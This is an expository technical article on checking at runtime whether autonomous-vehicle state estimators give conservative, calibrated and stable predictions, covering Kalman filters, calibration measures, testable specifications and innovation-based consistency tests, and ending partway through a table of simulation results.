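# Checking at Runtime That State Predictions Are Conservative and Stable, for Single Agents and for Agents That Predict One Another

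## What a state estimator promises and why it is checked while running

Autonomous machines such as robots, aircraft and self-driving cars act on estimates of the world. Their sensors are noisy and cover only part of a scene, so software combines the readings into a best guess of where things are, how fast they are moving and where they will be in a few seconds, along with a figure for how far off that guess may be. Safety arguments depend heavily on that figure. Runtime checking tests it while the machine is operating, by comparing predictions with what then happens. Engineers want each prediction to be conservative, meaning that its stated uncertainty is no smaller than its actual uncertainty, and a series of predictions to be stable, meaning that they change no more than new information warrants.

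The *state* is the set of quantities that describe the world at a given moment and that a decision depends on. For a car about to cross a junction, the state includes the position and speed of the car on the other road. An *estimator* turns measurements into a probability distribution over present or future states. A *state prediction* is the estimator's distribution for the state at a specified later time.

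Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, uses the example of a robot near a cliff to explain why a state estimator needs to give a distribution. A single number, 1.5 metres, does not give the robot's planner enough information to choose a safety margin. Suppose that 1.5 metres is the estimated distance to the edge and that the errors are Gaussian. With a variance of 0.3 square metres, the chance that the robot is already over the edge is about 0.3%. With a variance of 1 square metre, it is nearly 7%, even though the best guess is still 1.5 metres.

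The *mean* of a distribution is its centre. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the *standard deviation*, has the same units as the quantity itself. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (Pei, Fussell and colleagues, 2017) uses these numbers to describe two kinds of measurement error. A sensor has a bias if the mean of its readings differs from the true value. The scatter of readings around their mean is random error, which the variance describes. Averaging many readings reduces the random error but not the bias. A moving vehicle's state changes between readings, so an estimator has to weigh each reading as it arrives.

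### One step of a Kalman filter

The classic state estimator is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán invented in 1960. It alternates between predicting the state from a model of motion and correcting the prediction with a measurement.

Take a car whose estimated position is 20 metres along a road, with a variance of 3 square metres, and whose speed is 10 metres per second. One second later the motion model puts the mean at 30 metres. The filter also adds some variance, say 1, for whatever the driver does that the model leaves out, so the prediction has a variance of 4. Now a radar reading arrives: 34 metres, from a sensor with a variance of 12. The difference between the measurement and the prediction, 4 metres here, is the *innovation*. The filter moves part of the way towards the reading, and the fraction it moves is the Kalman gain, the prediction's variance divided by the sum of the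 two variances:

K = 4 / (4 + 12) = 0.25

new mean = 30 + 0.25 × 4 = 31 metres

new variance = (1 − 0.25) × 4 = 3 square metres

The cycle then starts again from 31 metres and a variance of 3.

The formula for the new variance does not use the radar reading. If the radar had returned 60 metres, the filter would have moved its mean to 37.5 and still reported a variance of 3. The reported variance depends entirely on the noise figures that the filter's designer supplied. Suppose fog doubles the radar's standard deviation, so that its true variance is 48, but the filter's noise figures are not changed. The gain stays at 0.25, and the true error variance after the step is 0.75² × 4 + 0.25² × 48 = 5.25. If the fog lasts, the true error variance climbs towards 8.1, while the filter still reports 3.

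Most states have several components, and their errors are usually related. The *covariance* measures how much two errors tend to vary together. For example, an estimator that places a car too far forward has probably also overestimated its speed. Pei and colleagues show that a filter that measures only position can use the covariance to correct its estimate of speed as well. Ignoring the covariance is dangerous because it can make the estimate seem more certain than it is. With a position variance of 3, a speed variance of 1 and a covariance of 1, the variance of the position one second later is 3 + 1 + 2 × 1 = 6, before allowing for what the driver does. An estimator that ignored the covariance would calculate 4.

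### Accurate, calibrated, conservative, sharp

An estimator can be good or bad in several ways that everyday language doesn't distinguish. It is *accurate* if its best guesses are close to the truth. It is *calibrated* if events that it gives probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. It is *conservative* if the uncertainty or risk it claims is at least as large as the true one. Its *sharpness* is how narrow its predictions are, regardless of the outcome. The table compares four estimators of a car's position, all unbiased with Gaussian errors.

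| True standard deviation of the errors | Claimed standard deviation | Outcomes within two claimed standard deviations | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2 m | about 95% | calibrated |
| 2 m | 1 m | about 68% | overconfident |
| 2 m | 4 m | over 99.9% | conservative, less sharp |
| 5 m | 5 m | about 95% | calibrated, less accurate |

The overconfident estimator has the same errors as the calibrated one above it, so a test of accuracy alone would pass both. Suppose a planner stays two claimed standard deviations away from another car's estimated position. With the overconfident estimator, the car would be outside that margin in roughly one case in three, although the planner allowed for only one in twenty. The estimator that is off by 5 metres is safer to plan with, because the uncertainty it reports makes the planner leave more room.

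For this reason, the tests that Valentin recommends for safety-critical use can be made one-sided, so that they reject overconfident estimators and accept cautious ones. But an estimator that always reported a standard deviation of a kilometre would pass every one-sided test, and a car relying on it would never move. A useful estimator therefore has to report as little uncertainty as it can without understating its errors.

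None of this can be judged from a single case. If a car ends up three standard deviations from its predicted position, the estimator may still be good and the driver unusual. Valentin simulates draws from a perfectly calibrated forecaster to show how slowly the evidence builds. With ten samples per draw, the share of outcomes inside the forecaster's intervals can differ so much from the claimed share that the forecaster looks conservative in one draw and overconfident in the next.

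### What the safety argument takes from the estimator

Safety arguments for autonomous machines usually have two parts. The first is that the planner, the component that chooses actions, chooses safely if the predictions it receives meet a specification. The second is that the predictions do meet it, which someone else has to show.

*Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) gives explicit conditions under which a safety monitor does not overstate the probability that a system will stay safe over the next few time steps. Before deployment, the system is reduced to a model with finitely many states, and the lowest probability of staying safe from each state is computed and stored in a table. During operation, the estimator assigns a probability to each state, and the monitor reports the average of the table entries weighted by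 those probabilities. The paper proves that the true probability of staying safe is at least as high as the reported one if the model is conservative, the estimator is calibrated, and the monitor's output gives no further information about safety once the true state is known.

When the condition on the estimator fails, the monitor can overstate the chance of safety. Suppose the estimator gives 90% to a state from which the system stays safe with probability 0.99, and 10% to a state from which it stays safe with probability 0.50. The monitor reports 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.941. If the estimator is overconfident, and in cases like this one the system is really in the dangerous state 40% of the time, the true chance of safety is about 0.79. Every entry in the table is still correct and so is the averaging, so checking the monitor line by line would not reveal the error.

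Cleaveland and colleagues tested their monitor on two simulated water tanks that must neither empty nor overflow. Of 500 runs, 74 ended in failure. The estimator's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by less than 0.01 on average, so the assumption held in this case, and the monitor was well calibrated too. The average gap between reported and actual safety was about 0.003 when the monitor used the full distribution and 0.016 when it used only the mean. This is encouraging, although the simulated sensors had noise of known variance and an occasional false reading of "empty" or "full", and sensor errors on a road are not so well known in advance.

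In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) note that any verified system loses its guarantee when it leaves the circumstances its proof assumed, and that computing a new one on the spot is rarely feasible. They therefore propose monitoring the assumptions, so that the system can switch to a backup controller, carry out a recovery manoeuvre or call for human help when an assumption looks doubtful.

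A crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 involved an overconfident prediction. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, explained its recall of 270 vehicles in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. At speeds above 40 miles per hour, when another car crept out of a side driveway and then stopped, the Zoox software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep coming. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the robotaxi slowed and steered right to make way for a car that had stopped to let it pass. Nobody was hurt. Slowing and steering right was a sensible response to the predicted movement, so this sort of fault is hard to detect from the planner's behaviour. The recall report doesn't state how confident the prediction was, so readers can't tell how far it was from calibrated, but Zoox identified the confidence as part of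 the defect, along with the prediction itself.

### Why testing before deployment is not enough

Because so much depends on the estimator, developers should test it thoroughly before release, and they do. But such a test covers only the conditions included in it.

Classical filters come with a mathematical guarantee, but only for the noise and motion that their designers assumed. As Valentin points out, learned predictors, such as the neural networks that forecast other drivers' movements, have no comparable guarantee. Any claim about their calibration therefore rests on testing alone, which can easily miss rare failures. A system that fails on one drive in a thousand has a 37% chance of completing a thousand test drives without a fault. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) starts from the premise that validation on data is not enough where even a rare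 failure can be catastrophic. It develops a method that gathers statistical evidence during operation and raises an alarm when enough has built up.

In December 2023 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, encountered a case of this kind in Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a tow truck pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car mispredicted the pickup's motion and touched it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car touched the same pickup. Waymo called the configuration exceptionally rare, which is probably right, and a test set is least likely to contain rare configurations. The second contact is more instructive because the first had already shown that the fleet's predictions were wrong.

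Noise can also change, as in the foggy radar example. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) deals with aircraft that use a camera to estimate their position relative to a runway. A Kalman filter treats the variance of its measurements as known, but the error of a neural network reading an image is not a fixed property of the hardware. The paper therefore has the network output an uncertainty with each estimate, and adapts a consistency check that satellite-navigation receivers use to find faulty signals.

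Other agents add a further difficulty because, unlike fog, they react to what the car does. The Las Vegas driver, for example, stopped to yield to the robotaxi. Recordings of how people behaved around last year's software may therefore be a poor guide to how they will behave around this year's. The problem gets worse when the other agent is also a machine making predictions.

Runtime checks also have limits. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) notes that better calibration cannot recover a hazard that the model has no way of representing. If a predictor cannot represent a vehicle travelling backwards at an angle, widening its error bars only crudely compensates. A runtime check can show that something is wrong, but people still have to find the cause. *CUBICS* (2026), a study of how to estimate the performance of learned components in changing situations,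 also observes that runtime monitors typically report whether a constraint has failed, without a measured confidence in the probability of failure.

### Two vehicles and one moment

A simple example illustrates the checks with numbers. Vehicle A is approaching a junction, and vehicle B is coming along the crossing road. A's estimator predicts where B will be at a fixed time T, when A would be in the middle of the junction. It makes this prediction four, three, two and one seconds before T. As T gets closer, the estimator reports smaller standard deviations of 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres, which correspond to variances of 16, 9, 4 and 1 square metres. The table shows one possible series of predicted positions, in metres along B's road.

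| Time before T | Claimed standard deviation | Claimed variance | Predicted position at T | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 4 m | 16 m² | 50 m | – |
| 3 s | 3 m | 9 m² | 55 m | +5 m |
| 2 s | 2 m | 4 m² | 50 m | −5 m |
| 1 s | 1 m | 1 m² | 53 m | +3 m |

One check is whether the errors are larger than claimed. Suppose B is at 52.5 metres when T arrives. The four errors are then 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 0.5 metres, and each is at most 1.25 times its claimed standard deviation. These errors don't suggest overconfidence, but one encounter is weak evidence, and weaker than four errors might suggest, because all four concern the same outcome.

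The other question is whether successive predictions of the same moment change too much. These move forward 5 metres, back 5 and forward 3, and a planner that followed them might choose to brake, then go, then brake again within two seconds. An estimator does need to revise its predictions as new measurements arrive. But if it uses its information well, the direction of its next revision should be unpredictable, and the size of its revisions should be consistent with the reduction in its reported uncertainty.

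Neither check can replace the other. An estimator that predicted 50 metres all four times would be perfectly stable, but badly overconfident if B turned out to be at 65. The stability check can also help sooner, because A can examine its first revision three seconds before T but can't measure its errors until T.

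## Writing a specification that can be tested

An *estimator specification* is a testable statement of how accurate, cautious and stable an estimator's predictions must be, and under what conditions. If vehicle A's engineers want to test whether predictions of B's position are "conservative enough" and "stable enough", they have to decide which quantity to measure, over which cases, and what value counts as a failure. "Conservative" has several formal definitions, and an estimator can meet one and fail another.

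### Three definitions of conservative

For Gaussian distributions, engineers usually define conservatism through the covariance, as Lubold and Taylor (2019) explain in *Formal Definitions of Conservative PDFs*. Write P for the covariance matrix that the estimator claims and S for the true mean squared error matrix, which holds the average squares and products of the errors. The estimator is conservative if

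xᵀ(P − S)x ≥ 0 for every vector x.

In words, the claimed variance of any weighted combination of the state's components that a planner might use is at least that combination's true mean squared error. The earlier estimator that ignored the covariance between a car's position and speed fails this test. Its variances of 3 and 1 were right, but it understated the variance of the position one second later. If it claimed 4 and 2 instead, still with zero covariance, it would pass.

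Variance is a poor guide when a distribution has more than one peak. Suppose B's position at T follows a Gaussian with a mean of 50 metres and a standard deviation of 5, but A's estimator predicts that B will be close to 40 metres or close to 60, with equal probability and a standard deviation of 1 metre around each. The predicted variance is 101 square metres and the true one is 25, yet the estimator gives almost no probability to positions between 45 and 55 metres, where B will be about two-thirds of the time.

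Lubold and Taylor make this objection and propose a stricter definition. The claimed and true distributions each have a smallest region that contains a given probability α. The claimed distribution is strictly conservative if, for every α, its region contains the true distribution's region. For two Gaussians with the same mean, this agrees with the matrix definition. But the regions shrink towards the peak as α falls, so the two distributions must peak at the same point. A Gaussian estimate whose peak is a centimetre off therefore fails, however wide it is.

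Nobody knows the true distribution on a real road, so a runtime specification usually relies on coverage, which needs only outcomes. A *prediction region* is a set that, according to the estimator, contains the future state with at least a stated probability. Its *coverage* is the fraction of cases in which the outcome falls inside. The clause is then

coverage ≥ 1 − α,

with α = 0.05 for a 95% region. This works for distributions of any shape, but it treats a car half a metre outside the region and a car 30 metres outside it as the same miss.

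A planner often needs B's whole path, and a clause that requires 95% coverage at each moment doesn't guarantee 95% coverage of the path. Suppose the estimator gives a 95% region for each of ten moments. If misses at different moments were independent, B would stay inside all ten regions in 0.95¹⁰ of encounters, or about 60%. The figure would be 95% if the misses always came together and 50% if no two ever did. Real errors tend to persist from one moment to the next, so the figure usually lies between 60% and 95%, but the per-moment clause doesn't determine where. To guarantee 95% for the whole path however the misses are related, the engineers can allow a miss rate of 0.5% at each moment. With Gaussian errors, that widens each region from 1.96 to 2.81 standard deviations on either side.

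Some estimators report the probability of an event, such as "the junction will be clear at T". For these, Ruchkin and colleagues set a one-sided measure beside two standard ones. Let M be the reported probability and A the event, here a desirable one:

Expected calibration error: ECE = average of |Pr(A | M) − M|

Maximum calibration error: MCE = max over p of |Pr(A | M = p) − p|

Conservative calibration error: CCE = max over p of [p − Pr(A | M = p)]

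Suppose a monitor reports a 0.9 chance that a junction is clear in half the cases and 0.6 in the other half, and the junction is actually clear in 85% of the first half and 75% of the second. The ECE is 0.10 and the MCE is 0.15. The CCE is 0.05, because the larger error is an underestimate, which is safe. A monitor is conservative if its CCE is zero or less. In practice engineers sort the reports into bins, and because the CCE depends only on the worst bin, a bin with few cases can decide the result.

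### From the estimator to the safety claim

A clause about the estimator is useful if it supports a claim about the whole system. The safety monitor of Cleaveland and colleagues shows how such a step works. If G(s) is the entry for state s in its table of safety probabilities, and b(s) is the estimator's probability for s, the monitor reports the sum of b(s) × G(s), and the theorem is that

Pr(safe | monitor reports p) ≥ p for every p.

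The proof splits the probability of safety by true state. By assumption, the monitor's output adds no information about safety once the state is known, so each state contributes its own probability of staying safe. Calibration lets us replace the true frequency of each state with b(s). We then replace each state's real safety probability with G(s). Because the model is conservative, this cannot raise the total, which is now p.

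The middle step of the proof needs a stronger condition than the paper's definition of calibration. The definition considers each state separately and requires that, whenever the estimator gives a state probability p, that state is the true one in a fraction p of cases. The proof needs the frequencies to match the estimator's probabilities among all the cases in which the monitor reports the same figure. The following estimator meets the definition but violates the theorem's conclusion. It makes three reports equally often, and the probabilities of staying safe when starting in states X, Y and Z are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8.

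| Estimator's report | True frequencies in these cases | Monitor reports | True probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y, 50% each | X 20%, Y 80% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| X or Z, 50% each | X 80%, Z 20% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Y or Z, 50% each | Y 20%, Z 80% | 0.65 | 0.74 |

When the estimator gives any state a 50% probability, that state is the true one half the time. But when the monitor reports a 0.75 probability of safety, the system stays safe in only 60% of cases. A specification can address this mismatch by including a requirement on the monitor's output, a single number that is easy to compare with outcomes.

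The other assumption, that the model is conservative, also needs evidence. In the water-tank study, the model covers everything the real tanks can do, but its sensor errors are averages from 100 simulated runs, and nobody has proved that they are conservative. Cleaveland and colleagues checked this indirectly by giving the monitor the true water levels. The average gap between reported and actual safety was 0.0129, of which only 0.0046 came from bins where the monitor was overconfident. With the estimator's full distribution, the overconfident part was 0.0009. These gaps are small, but they were measured on a small system. Even for that system, filling the table meant checking 51,005 starting states, which took a server with 80 processors about a day.

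Ruchkin and colleagues study systems whose safety proof depends on several assumptions. Their method, *confidence composition*, proves safety under explicit assumptions, builds and calibrates a monitor for each one, and then combines the monitors' outputs into one confidence value. If the assumptions are sufficient for safety, the system is safe at least as often as they all hold, so a bound on the CCE for the assumptions also bounds the CCE for safety.

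Combining the outputs is harder. The natural choice for two assumptions is to multiply the two confidences, but the paper's limit on the CCE of the product is 0.25 even when both monitors are perfect. The proof uses only the fact that each confidence is at least as large as the product, so when the product is 0.5, it guarantees only that both assumptions hold with probability at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The limit is looser than it has to be, because under the paper's own independence conditions, the product of two perfect monitors' confidences never overstates the probability that both assumptions hold.

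Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that must gather speed to climb a hill and on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. They calibrated the monitors twice, the second time giving cases where an assumption failed four times the weight of other cases. The table gives the safety-prediction errors of the product and of a logistic regression fitted to joint data from both monitors.

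| Combination | Calibration | Car ECE | Car CCE | Underwater ECE | Underwater CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | neutral | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Product | cautious | 0.223 | 0.176 | 0.310 | −0.080 |
| Logistic regression | neutral | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.079 | 0.143 |
| Logistic regression | cautious | 0.276 | −0.237 | 0.258 | −0.048 |

In every row, the added caution roughly doubled or tripled the ECE. For the car's product, it barely lowered the CCE, because one of the car's two monitors had become more cautious on average but less cautious when it reported 90% or more, and those high reports determined the CCE. An engineer who turns up the caution setting therefore has to measure the CCE again to check that the result is conservative.

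### Why a calibration clause is too weak

An estimator can satisfy a one-sided clause with absurdly wide regions. Requiring exact calibration doesn't guarantee a useful forecast either. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, the second because it rains on half of the days.

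The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, does separate them. The outcome counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so the scores are 0 and 0.25. Foster and Hart split the Brier score into two parts:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast. The refinement score is the variance of the outcomes among days with the same forecast. It is low if the forecaster separates rainy days from dry days well. In the example, both calibration scores are zero, so the difference of 0.25 comes entirely from refinement.

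A forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Vohra opened up the subject with this result in the 1990s, and they outline the proof in their survey *Calibration* (2011). They treat forecasting as a game in which Nature chooses the sequence of wet and dry days and the forecaster loses an amount equal to the calibration score. Each forecast must be one of the values 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1.

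Suppose Nature must first announce the probabilities it will use. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted value, which keeps the expected calibration score over a long run to at most about 1/k. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster can do equally well when it must commit to a strategy first. So some strategy keeps the expected score that low against every possible sequence, without any knowledge of the weather. The strategy must be random, because Nature could contradict any forecast it could predict exactly.

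Other tests have the same problem. Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni that if a test gives a verdict after a finite time, and a forecaster who reports the true probabilities almost always passes it, then an ignorant forecaster has a strategy for passing it just as reliably.

One reply is to add a clause on sharpness or on a *proper score*, a score such as Brier's that is best on average for a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. Sandroni's theorem does not apply to an upper limit on the Brier score, because such a limit sometimes fails a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. If every day's rain depends on the toss of a fair coin, the best expected Brier score is 0.25, and a limit of 0.1 rejects a forecaster who correctly gives a 50% chance of rain. This is acceptable for a vehicle. In thick fog, an estimator may report its uncertainty correctly and still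 be too uncertain to act on. A should then wait, even though the estimator needs no repair.

Another reply is to require calibration within named situations. Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026), in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, a tutorial at the machine-learning conference ICML, imagine a hospital where half of all patients develop sepsis, but 80% of the women and 20% of the men. A forecast of 50% for everyone is calibrated overall and wrong by 30 percentage points for each sex. *Multicalibration* requires the forecast to be calibrated within every group g on a chosen list:

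max over g of [share of cases in g × ECE within g] ≤ ε

Weighting errors by group size suits statistics better than safety. A situation that makes up 1% of encounters and has an average error of 0.5 adds only 0.005 to the total. Errors on a pickup towed backwards and at an angle would therefore barely change the total. A safety specification should drop the weight and limit the error in each situation separately.

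The list must also contain the right situations. Foster and Vohra describe weather that repeats the pattern dry, dry, wet, wet. A constant 50% forecast of rain is calibrated over all days, over the odd days and over the even days, yet it always rains after two dry days. Collina and colleagues suggest choosing the groups by what the decision-maker will do. If A's planner either goes or waits, this gives only two groups, the cases where it goes and the cases where it waits, and the predictions must be unbiased in each.

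### Scores that favour the wrong estimator

Calibration measures have another weakness when developers use them to choose between versions of an estimator. A measure is *truthful* if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the best expected score by reporting them. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* that the measures in common use were either far from truthful or, like the Brier score, not really measures of calibration.

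Their example consists of blocks of three events: a fair coin toss, an event that never happens and an event that always happens. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over many blocks the tosses don't split exactly evenly, so the honest forecaster has a small calibration error. A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the toss. If the toss succeeds, it says 50% again for the event that never happens. If the toss fails, it says 50% again for the event that always happens. In every block it says 50% twice and exactly one of those two events happens, so its calibration error is zero.

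Tuning or selecting a vehicle's estimator by calibration error can favor this behavior, even though nobody designs for it. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing every prediction with the average prediction never raises the error on the calibration measures known at the time, whatever the outcomes. A developer who compares two estimators by such a measure may therefore discard the more informative one.

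Hartline and colleagues propose a measure without this flaw for cases scored as a single batch, the *averaged two-bin calibration error*. Choose a cut-off q at random between 0 and 1. Add up the differences between report and outcome for all reports below q, do the same for those at or above q, square the two totals, add them and divide by T², where T is the number of cases. The measure is the average of this over all values of q. Its expected value is the same quantity calculated with the true probabilities in place of the outcomes, plus

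(1/T²) × the sum of pₜ(1 − pₜ),

where pₜ is the true probability in case t. The reports can't change this last term, and the rest is zero for a truthful forecaster. It is also zero for a forecaster who always reports the exact average of the true probabilities, so this measure doesn't replace a sharpness clause.

A runtime check scores predictions in sequence rather than as a single batch, because A learns the outcome of each encounter before it predicts the next. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove that in this setting no measure that separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters can be exactly truthful. Suppose a forecaster predicts n fair coin tosses and then n events that are certain to happen. Very rarely, every toss lands tails. A forecaster who gave heads a 50% chance each time then looks badly calibrated, and can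 look calibrated again by giving the certain events a 50% chance too.

The chance of n failures in a row is 2⁻ⁿ, so there is little to gain on average. Gokul and colleagues also show that ignoring a small allowance for sampling error and adding the average squared error with a small weight makes a suitable calibration measure almost exactly truthful. This supports looking at the squared error whenever developers compare calibration.

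### How many cases a clause needs

A specification shouldn't contain a number that nobody can check. Suppose A's engineers want to show that a region misses less than a fraction p of the time, and they observe n independent cases without a miss. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(20) / p, or about 3/p.

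For one miss in a thousand, this means about 3,000 cases. If one of them is a miss, the requirement rises to about 4,700. The cases must also be independent, so A's four predictions in one encounter count as one case at most. If the clause applies separately to ten situations, each needs its own 3,000 cases.

To show that it meets a clause, an estimator has to do better than the clause requires. At a limit of 5%, the rule requires 59 cases without a miss. An estimator that misses exactly 5% of the time would pass only one attempt in twenty, while one that misses 1% of the time would pass more than half.

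Aviation sets limits that are far too strict to verify by such counting. An *integrity requirement* limits how often a navigation system may give a dangerously wrong position without a timely warning, and for landing approaches the limit is on the order of one in ten million. Verifying that by counting alone would take about 30 million approaches without a failure, so engineers combine data with a model. They fit a distribution with tails at least as heavy as those of the measured errors, and add assumed rates for faults such as a failing satellite. If the errors are Gaussian, a one-in-ten-million error is 5.3 standard deviations from the mean, while 3,000 cases give little evidence beyond about 3.3, so the model has to cover the range between. Nobody has an equally trusted model of how drivers behave at junctions, so A's specification should keep to limits that can be checked by counting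 a fleet's cases.

### A specification for the two vehicles

The following specification covers A's predictions of B's position at time T. The numbers are illustrative.

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Conditions | B is a car or van travelling at 5 to 20 metres per second, visibility is above 150 metres, and A has tracked B for at least a second |
| Situations checked separately | Daylight, darkness, rain, and B pulling out of a side driveway |
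| Coverage at each prediction | B's position at T is within two claimed standard deviations in at least 95% of encounters |
| Coverage of the whole series | All four predictions are within three claimed standard deviations in at least 98% of encounters |
| Risk when A goes | B is in the junction at T no more often than the estimator claimed, and in fewer than one crossing in 1,000 |
| Fluctuation | The sum of squared revisions averages at most 1.2 times the fall in claimed variance |
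| Sharpness | The claimed standard deviations are at most 5, 4, 2.5 and 1.25 metres in at least 90% of encounters |
| False alarms | An estimator that meets every clause has at most a 1% chance of causing an alarm during the life of a software release |
| Delay | If the true errors grow to twice the claimed size, an alarm follows within 50 encounters in 95% of cases |

An efficient estimator's squared revisions add up, on average, to the fall in its variance, and the fluctuation limit is based on this fact. In the junction example, the claimed variance falls from 16 to 1 square metre, so the limit is 1.2 × 15 = 18 square metres. This clause depends on the sharpness clause, because an estimator with a claimed standard deviation of 10 metres at the start would have a limit of 1.2 × 99, or about 119 square metres, and could swing back and forth without exceeding it.

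A calibrated estimator only barely satisfies the coverage clauses. With Gaussian errors, two standard deviations cover 95.4% of outcomes, so a test would need nearly 6,000 encounters to have a 50% chance of proving that coverage is above 95%. The engineers therefore have to decide whether compliance or a breach must be proved. Before release, they can require the developer to prove compliance, which in practice means claiming somewhat wider regions. During operation, the monitor raises an alarm only when the outcomes are strong evidence of a breach.

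The last two clauses involve a tradeoff, since a monitor that waits for stronger evidence raises fewer false alarms but detects real faults later. The delay clause also has to specify the size of the fault. If the errors double, about 32% of outcomes fall outside two claimed standard deviations instead of 5%, and a few dozen encounters are enough to detect the change. If the risk when A goes rises from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, even several thousand crossings may not be enough, and no choice of test will reduce the number needed to 50.

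## Checking predictions against measurements as they arrive

Vehicle A learns where B is at time T only when T arrives. But its estimator also predicts each radar reading before the radar returns it, so every reading is a small test of the estimator. Engineers compare the square of the innovation, which is the difference between the reading and its prediction, with the variance that the estimator predicted for it. They need the variance because a difference of 4 metres is unremarkable if the predicted standard deviation was 4 metres, but alarming if it was half a metre.

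### Two normalised errors

Write e for the difference between the true state and the estimate, and P for the covariance that the estimator claims. The *normalised estimation error squared*, or NEES, is

NEES = eᵀP⁻¹e.

For a single quantity, the normalized estimation error squared is e²/P, the squared error divided by the claimed variance. Engineers can compute it only in simulation or where a separate reference system supplies the true state, as *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out.

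The *normalised innovation squared*, or NIS, uses the innovation ν in place of the error:

NIS = νᵀS⁻¹ν, where S = HPHᵀ + R.

Here P is the claimed covariance just before the reading, H is the matrix that converts a state into the expected reading, and R is the covariance of the sensor noise. A moving vehicle has all of these quantities, so it can compute the NIS at every step.

If the estimator's model is right and the errors are Gaussian, both quantities follow a *chi-squared distribution*. This is the distribution of a sum of squares of independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the number of variables is its *degrees of freedom*. Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, gives a short derivation for the NIS. Rescale the innovation to u = S^(−1/2)ν. If S is the true covariance of ν, the covariance of u is

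S^(−1/2) S S^(−1/2) = I,

the identity matrix, so the components of u are independent and each has variance 1. The NIS is simply the sum of their squares:

νᵀS⁻¹ν = uᵀu = u₁² + … + uₘ².

The NIS of a reading with m components therefore has m degrees of freedom and an average of m. The same steps with e and P show that the NEES of a state with n components has n degrees of freedom and an average of n. If the variance in P is half the true variance in every direction, the average NEES doubles to 2n.

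### One reading, then five

The Kalman filter described earlier predicted that a car would be at 30 metres, with a variance of 4, and then received a radar reading of 34 metres from a sensor with a variance of 12. The innovation is 4 metres and its predicted variance is 4 + 12 = 16, so the NIS is 4²/16 = 1, the average for a correct filter. With one degree of freedom, 95% of a correct filter's NIS values are below 3.84, so the threshold here is an innovation of about 7.8 metres. A reading of 60 metres would give an NIS of 30²/16, or about 56, and the test would flag the step.

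Only large values count against an estimator that has to be conservative. A run of small values shows that the estimator is more cautious than it needs to be, which the sharpness clause covers. Textbook tests usually reject values in both tails. For the same 5% false-alarm rate, this raises the upper bound from 3.84 to 5.02 and makes the test less sensitive to overconfidence. A large value can come from a biased prediction or from too small a variance, and the test alone doesn't distinguish them.

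One reading carries little information, so engineers add up the NIS over several steps. A correct filter's innovations are independent, so the sum over k steps is chi-squared with k × m degrees of freedom. Suppose five successive innovations are 7, −6, 7, −5 and 6 metres, each with a claimed variance of 16. The five NIS values are 3.06, 2.25, 3.06, 1.56 and 2.25. Each is below 3.84, the 95% bound for a single step, but their sum is 12.19, which exceeds the 95% bound of 11.07 for five degrees of freedom, so the innovations are too large as a group.

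The NIS tests only the prediction of the next reading, while A's planner depends on predictions up to four seconds ahead. A can test its earlier predictions for time T when T arrives, if it adds the sensor's variance to the predicted variance. Two seconds before T, the estimator predicted that B would be at 50 metres, with a variance of 4. If a sensor with a variance of 1 then measures B at 52.5 metres, the normalised error is 2.5²/(4 + 1) = 1.25. But A checks all four predictions for T against the same measurement, so it can't compare the sum of their normalised errors with the bound for four degrees of freedom.

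### What extra sensors reveal

Piché (2014), in *Online tests of Kalman filter consistency*, examined how often the test detects a filter whose noise figures are badly wrong. He simulated an object moving along a line with small random accelerations, while a Kalman filter tracked its position and speed. The filter always assumed a variance of 1 for the measurement noise and an intensity of 1 for the *process noise*, the random part of the motion. Piché then changed the true values and counted how many of 100 steps fell outside the two-sided 95% bounds.

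| True noise compared with the filter's assumption | Flagged with one measurement per step | Flagged with five measurements per step |
|---|---|---|
| Both as assumed | 3% too high, 2% too low | 3% too high, 2% too low |
| Process noise ten times larger | 27% too high | 28% too high |
| Measurement noise ten times larger | 27% too high | 95% too high |
| Process noise ten times smaller | 2% too low | 2% too low |
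| Measurement noise ten times smaller | 3% too low | 56% too low |

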